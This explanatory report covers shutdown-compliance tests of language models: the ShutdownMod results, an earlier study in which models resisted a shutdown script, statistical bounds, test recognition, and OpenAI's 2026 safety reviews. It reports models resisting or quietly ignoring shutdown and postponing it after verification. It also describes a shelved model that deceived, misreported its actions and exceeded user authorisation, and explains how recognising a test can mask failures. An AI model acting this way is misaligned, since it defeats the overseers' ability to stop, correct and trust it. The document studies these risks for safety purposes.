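### Interrupting a model at work

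In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues built shutdown tests from recordings of language models working on computers. They cut each recording off partway through, inserted a request to stop, and let the tested model respond. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or simply issue its next command. It can also check who sent the request, though a model that stops without checking also passes. The model's instructions identify a trusted operator's cryptographic key, and a controller program will confirm that the request carries that operator's signature.

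The recordings come from three sources. SWE-bench Verified consists of faults in real software, Terminal-Bench 2 of hard command-line tasks, and SWE-chat of sessions in which developers worked with a coding assistant. The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each source, interrupted them at ten sampled points, and used six requests:

- a plain instruction to stop
- an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer
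- a production failure that requires the computing resources
- a scheduled shutdown
- a cancelled task
- a warning that the model has used 95% of its token budget

With seven models, this makes

7 × 3 × 50 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 trials

A response counts as non-compliant if the model postpones the shutdown, refuses it or tries to continue the task. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The table gives the rates for each model.

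| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

How often a model fails to comply also depends on the request and when it is made. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of the requests that mentioned a production failure and 2.3% of those that cancelled the task. Its failure rate fell from 21.6% for requests near the start of a recording to 2.9% for those near the end. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% near the start to 6.1% near the end.

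Most non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench contained no refusal. The model just issued its next command, so an operator who looked only for refusals and postponements would have missed most of the failures.

Some models continued even after the controller had confirmed the signature. These cases made up 11.4% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 60.8% on SWE-chat. In one, Kimi postponed a scheduled shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

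However, some postponements were not resistance. In SWE-chat, models agreed to stop but used the command for postponing in 46% of the classified failures to obey the plain instruction to stop, nearly all of them Qwen's. These models may have misunderstood the command.

### Requests without a signature

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the same requests without a trusted operator or any way to check a signature. They used one interruption point for each task and request, giving 300 trials per model on each benchmark. In these runs, Fable 5's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench was 23.0%, compared with 0% with the signature check.

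The two figures use different scoring rules. In the runs without a check, any response other than stopping counts as non-compliant. In the main runs, an empty or malformed response counts as no decision, and 6.1% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench responses were of this kind. The table therefore compares, for Terminal-Bench only, the percentage of responses in which each model did not register a stop. The last column is from a separate test in which the researchers hid an unauthorised stop request in data the model read during its task, such as a code file.

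| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

Removing the check made six of the seven models less likely to stop. DeepSeek was the exception, perhaps because the version with the check required a stricter reply format. Without the check, the token-budget warning alone accounted for about half of Fable 5's failures. Fable 5 ignored that warning in 70% of trials.

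Without a signature, a model has no reliable way to distinguish a genuine shutdown request from a planted one. Gemini nearly always stopped, so anyone who could plant text in a file could usually stop it. Fable 5 resisted almost all the planted requests but also ignored many genuine ones. A specification of good shutdown behaviour therefore has to define whose requests count and how the model can recognise them.

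A signature solves this only if the model checks it. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in 99.7% of the main Terminal-Bench trials but obtained a confirmed signature in 6.9%. All the requests in those trials were genuine, so the result does not show whether the model would have caught a forgery.

### A shutdown script within reach

An older experiment gave models more opportunity to interfere. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), as Thorstad summarizes it, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave 13 models a list of maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

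Three of the most capable models at the time, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

These rates are far higher than those in *ShutdownMod*, but they don't show that newer models have improved. The models Schlatter and colleagues tested had an unfinished task, a script they could tamper with and, at first, no instruction to allow the shutdown. The models Biyani and colleagues tested received an explicit order and a command for obeying it, and they couldn't tamper because the controller blocked every task command.

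Biyani and colleagues point out that a model would pass their test perfectly if it manipulated its operator into never sending a request. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the test measures obedience but not vigilance. The test also doesn't let the model sacrifice something to influence when it is shut down, as a test of Thornley's Neutrality would.

### Stated reasons and objectives

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the explanations in the non-compliant responses. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% described the request as suspicious and 22.0% put the task first. On SWE-bench, 14.4% said the work was nearly finished, and 52.1% gave no reason. The researchers warn that these labels do not establish what motivated a model.

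Most of the suspicious responses came from Qwen, and few of them included the signature check, although it had no downside and would have shown whether the sender was genuine. Doubt about the sender may have contributed to these failures, but it can't fully explain them unless the model also distrusted the check.

Even when a model's explanation matches its behaviour, the explanation can fit several objectives. A model that writes "I only need to submit the fix" might have the objective of completing tasks. It might instead have a habit of submitting before it ends a session, because every successful training session ended that way. Or it might have another objective that more running time would help it achieve, and be using the unfinished task as an excuse.

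Changing the situation can help distinguish these explanations. A tester could let the model submit its work and then ask it to stop. A habit of submitting work would no longer lead the model to continue, but a goal of running longer still would.

Thorstad reports that researchers at Google DeepMind did something similar with Schlatter and colleagues' maths task. When they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. A model that was trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after that message. At least in this task, the models had probably resisted because they were confused by conflicting instructions.

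This is evidence about claim (c), but only for the objectives that the situation could bring out. Biyani and colleagues give the model a task and check whether it resists shutdown to finish it, so their tests have the same limitation. A model could pass them all and still have acquired in training another objective that none of the tasks involved.

### From zero failures to an upper bound

Suppose a model fails to comply with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

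(1 − p)ⁿ

If we set this probability equal to 5% and solve for p, the answer is very close to 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. A tester who has seen no failures in n trials can therefore give 3/n as an upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence.

Grok complied in all 3,000 of its main SWE-bench trials, for which the formula gives a bound of

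3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

But those trials were not independent. There were 60 trials on each of 50 tasks, and trials on the same task shared the same instructions and software. If something in a task made Grok refuse to stop, it would probably affect many of that task's 60 trials. If 5% of all possible tasks had such a feature, a random sample of 50 would have a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of including none of them, and running more trials on the same 50 tasks would not lower that chance.

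Treating each task as a single trial avoids this problem. With n = 50, the bound is weaker, at about 6%, and it applies to a different quantity, the share of tasks on which Grok would fail at least once if someone interrupted it 60 times.

DeepSeek's results show how much the grouping matters. Its non-compliance rate on SWE-bench was 3.6%. If its 3,000 responses had been independent, a 95% interval would run from about 2.9% to 4.3%. Biyani and colleagues resampled whole tasks and got an interval from 1.5% to 6.2%, which is about three and a half times as wide. The 3,000 responses therefore contained about as much information as 240 independent ones. If Grok's responses were grouped to the same degree, its bound would be 3/240, or about 1.2%.

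For Grok itself, the same resampling method gives an interval from 0% to 0%, because every resample draws from the same 50 tasks, none of which had a failure. Biyani and colleagues note that such an interval does not establish that the risk is zero.

None of these bounds includes the uncertainty from the choice of requests. The researchers chose the six themselves, so the formula can't bound the failure rate on other requests. Even if they had drawn the six at random from everything an operator might write, a model that complied with all six could still fail on up to 39% of the others, because a model with that failure rate would comply with all six about 5% of the time (0.61⁶).

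A bound of 0.1% might also be too weak for a widely used model. If operators sent a million shutdown requests, a model with that failure rate would ignore about 1,000 of them. To support a bound of one in a million, testers would need about three million independent trials without a failure. Even that result would not rule out every failure, as a formal proof would for the class of failures it covers.

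### Situations outside the sample

These bounds apply only to situations like those the testers sampled. Without the signature check, for example, Grok stopped in all 300 SWE-bench trials, including the 50 that used the scheduled shutdown message, but it failed to stop in 34% of Terminal-Bench trials with the same message.

A bound calculated from the SWE-bench results would have been valid for faults in software, but not for command-line tasks. Biyani and colleagues also used three sources that all involve programming. They did not test scientific work or open-ended research, and they replayed recordings instead of interrupting running programs.

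To apply a bound to real use, the developer has to sample the test situations from real use or argue that the differences don't matter. SWE-chat comes closer to this because it contains real work, but the researchers selected sessions they could replay, which excluded those with images or very long histories.

A bound also applies to only one set of weights. Further training, even on unrelated tasks, produces a different policy, and the tests have to be run again to establish a bound for it.

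### When a model recognises the test

A model might behave differently in a test, even without any plan to deceive, because something in the input distinguishes tests from ordinary use. For example, the robot with two weights would have passed every test held during the day and still disabled its switch at night. A language model can detect much subtler signs, such as an artificial file name or a situation too dramatic to be real.

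The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose a model always complies when it recognises a test, and fails at some rate g when it does not. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests, the failure rate that testers observe is

(1 − r) · g

If r = 0.9, an upper bound of 0.1% on the observed rate allows g to be as high as 1%. If r = 0.99, g could be as high as 10%. If the model recognises every test, the results place no limit on g.

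The loss is worse when the trials come from only a few tasks. If the model recognises 45 of 50 tasks as tests, only five are informative. A model that complied on all five could still fail on up to 45% of the tasks it took for real work.

Testers usually don't know r. Biyani and colleagues tried to find out how recognisable their tests were by showing transcripts to two other language models and asking how likely each transcript was to come from a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. They took this method from *LURE* (2026), in which Ivanov and Africa build tests by replaying realistic interactions.

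| Source | Before the shutdown exchange | With the shutdown exchange |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| SWE-chat | 0.430 | 0.788 |

The SWE-chat sessions looked much less like tests, but adding the shutdown exchange raised their score considerably. A reference set of transcripts from real use averaged 0.807, so the judges evidently overestimate how often a transcript is a test. By this standard, the judges found the SWE-chat tests no more test-like than real use.

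The scores measure what the judges could recognise, and the tested models may have noticed other things. The scores also do not show that recognition improved any model's behaviour. Non-compliance was highest on Terminal-Bench, the source that looked most like a test, but the sources differ in too many other ways for this to show whether recognition affected behaviour.

Making tests more realistic lowers r. Testers can also compare a model's behaviour in tests that differ only in how artificial they look. If the results are the same, that is some evidence that recognising a test makes little difference to the model's behaviour, at least for the signs of a test that the testers varied.

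### Test results and release decisions in 2026

Developers need an argument to connect test results to a decision. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, they set out this argument in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case that relied on shutdown tests would have to explain why the tests represent that context, whether the model could have recognised that it was being tested, and what would limit the harm if the model failed despite passing the tests.

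In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation.

The proposed documentation covers containment, monitoring and training against misbehaviour. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another member of staff looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and that any senior reviewer can veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* adds that developers should set thresholds that block further progress and track whether models recognise tests. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not deployment.

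A safety case for training must predict the behavior of a policy that does not exist yet. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Tests of the smaller models cannot give a statistical bound for the larger one. They help only to the extent that the larger run produces similar dispositions, and the experiments on goal misgeneralization and inoculation show that small changes in training can alter a model's dispositions.

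Tests can give much stronger grounds for holding a model back. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

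OpenAI could make this decision from a few clear failures, without knowing how common such behaviour would be in every situation. Whether the model recognises tests also matters less here, because if a model misbehaves even when it might be under test, there is little reason to expect better elsewhere. The published accounts do not mention how GPT-6.1 Astra responded to shutdown requests.

OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Retraining can fix the problem, but repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. If five flawed models each have an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Developers can guard against this by reserving a second set of tests for the model they finally choose.

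By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It therefore monitors its most advanced models and trains them without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project does not need its own way of shutting down.

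A later proposal by OpenAI's leaders would have developers show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to cross a set capability level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce these limits.
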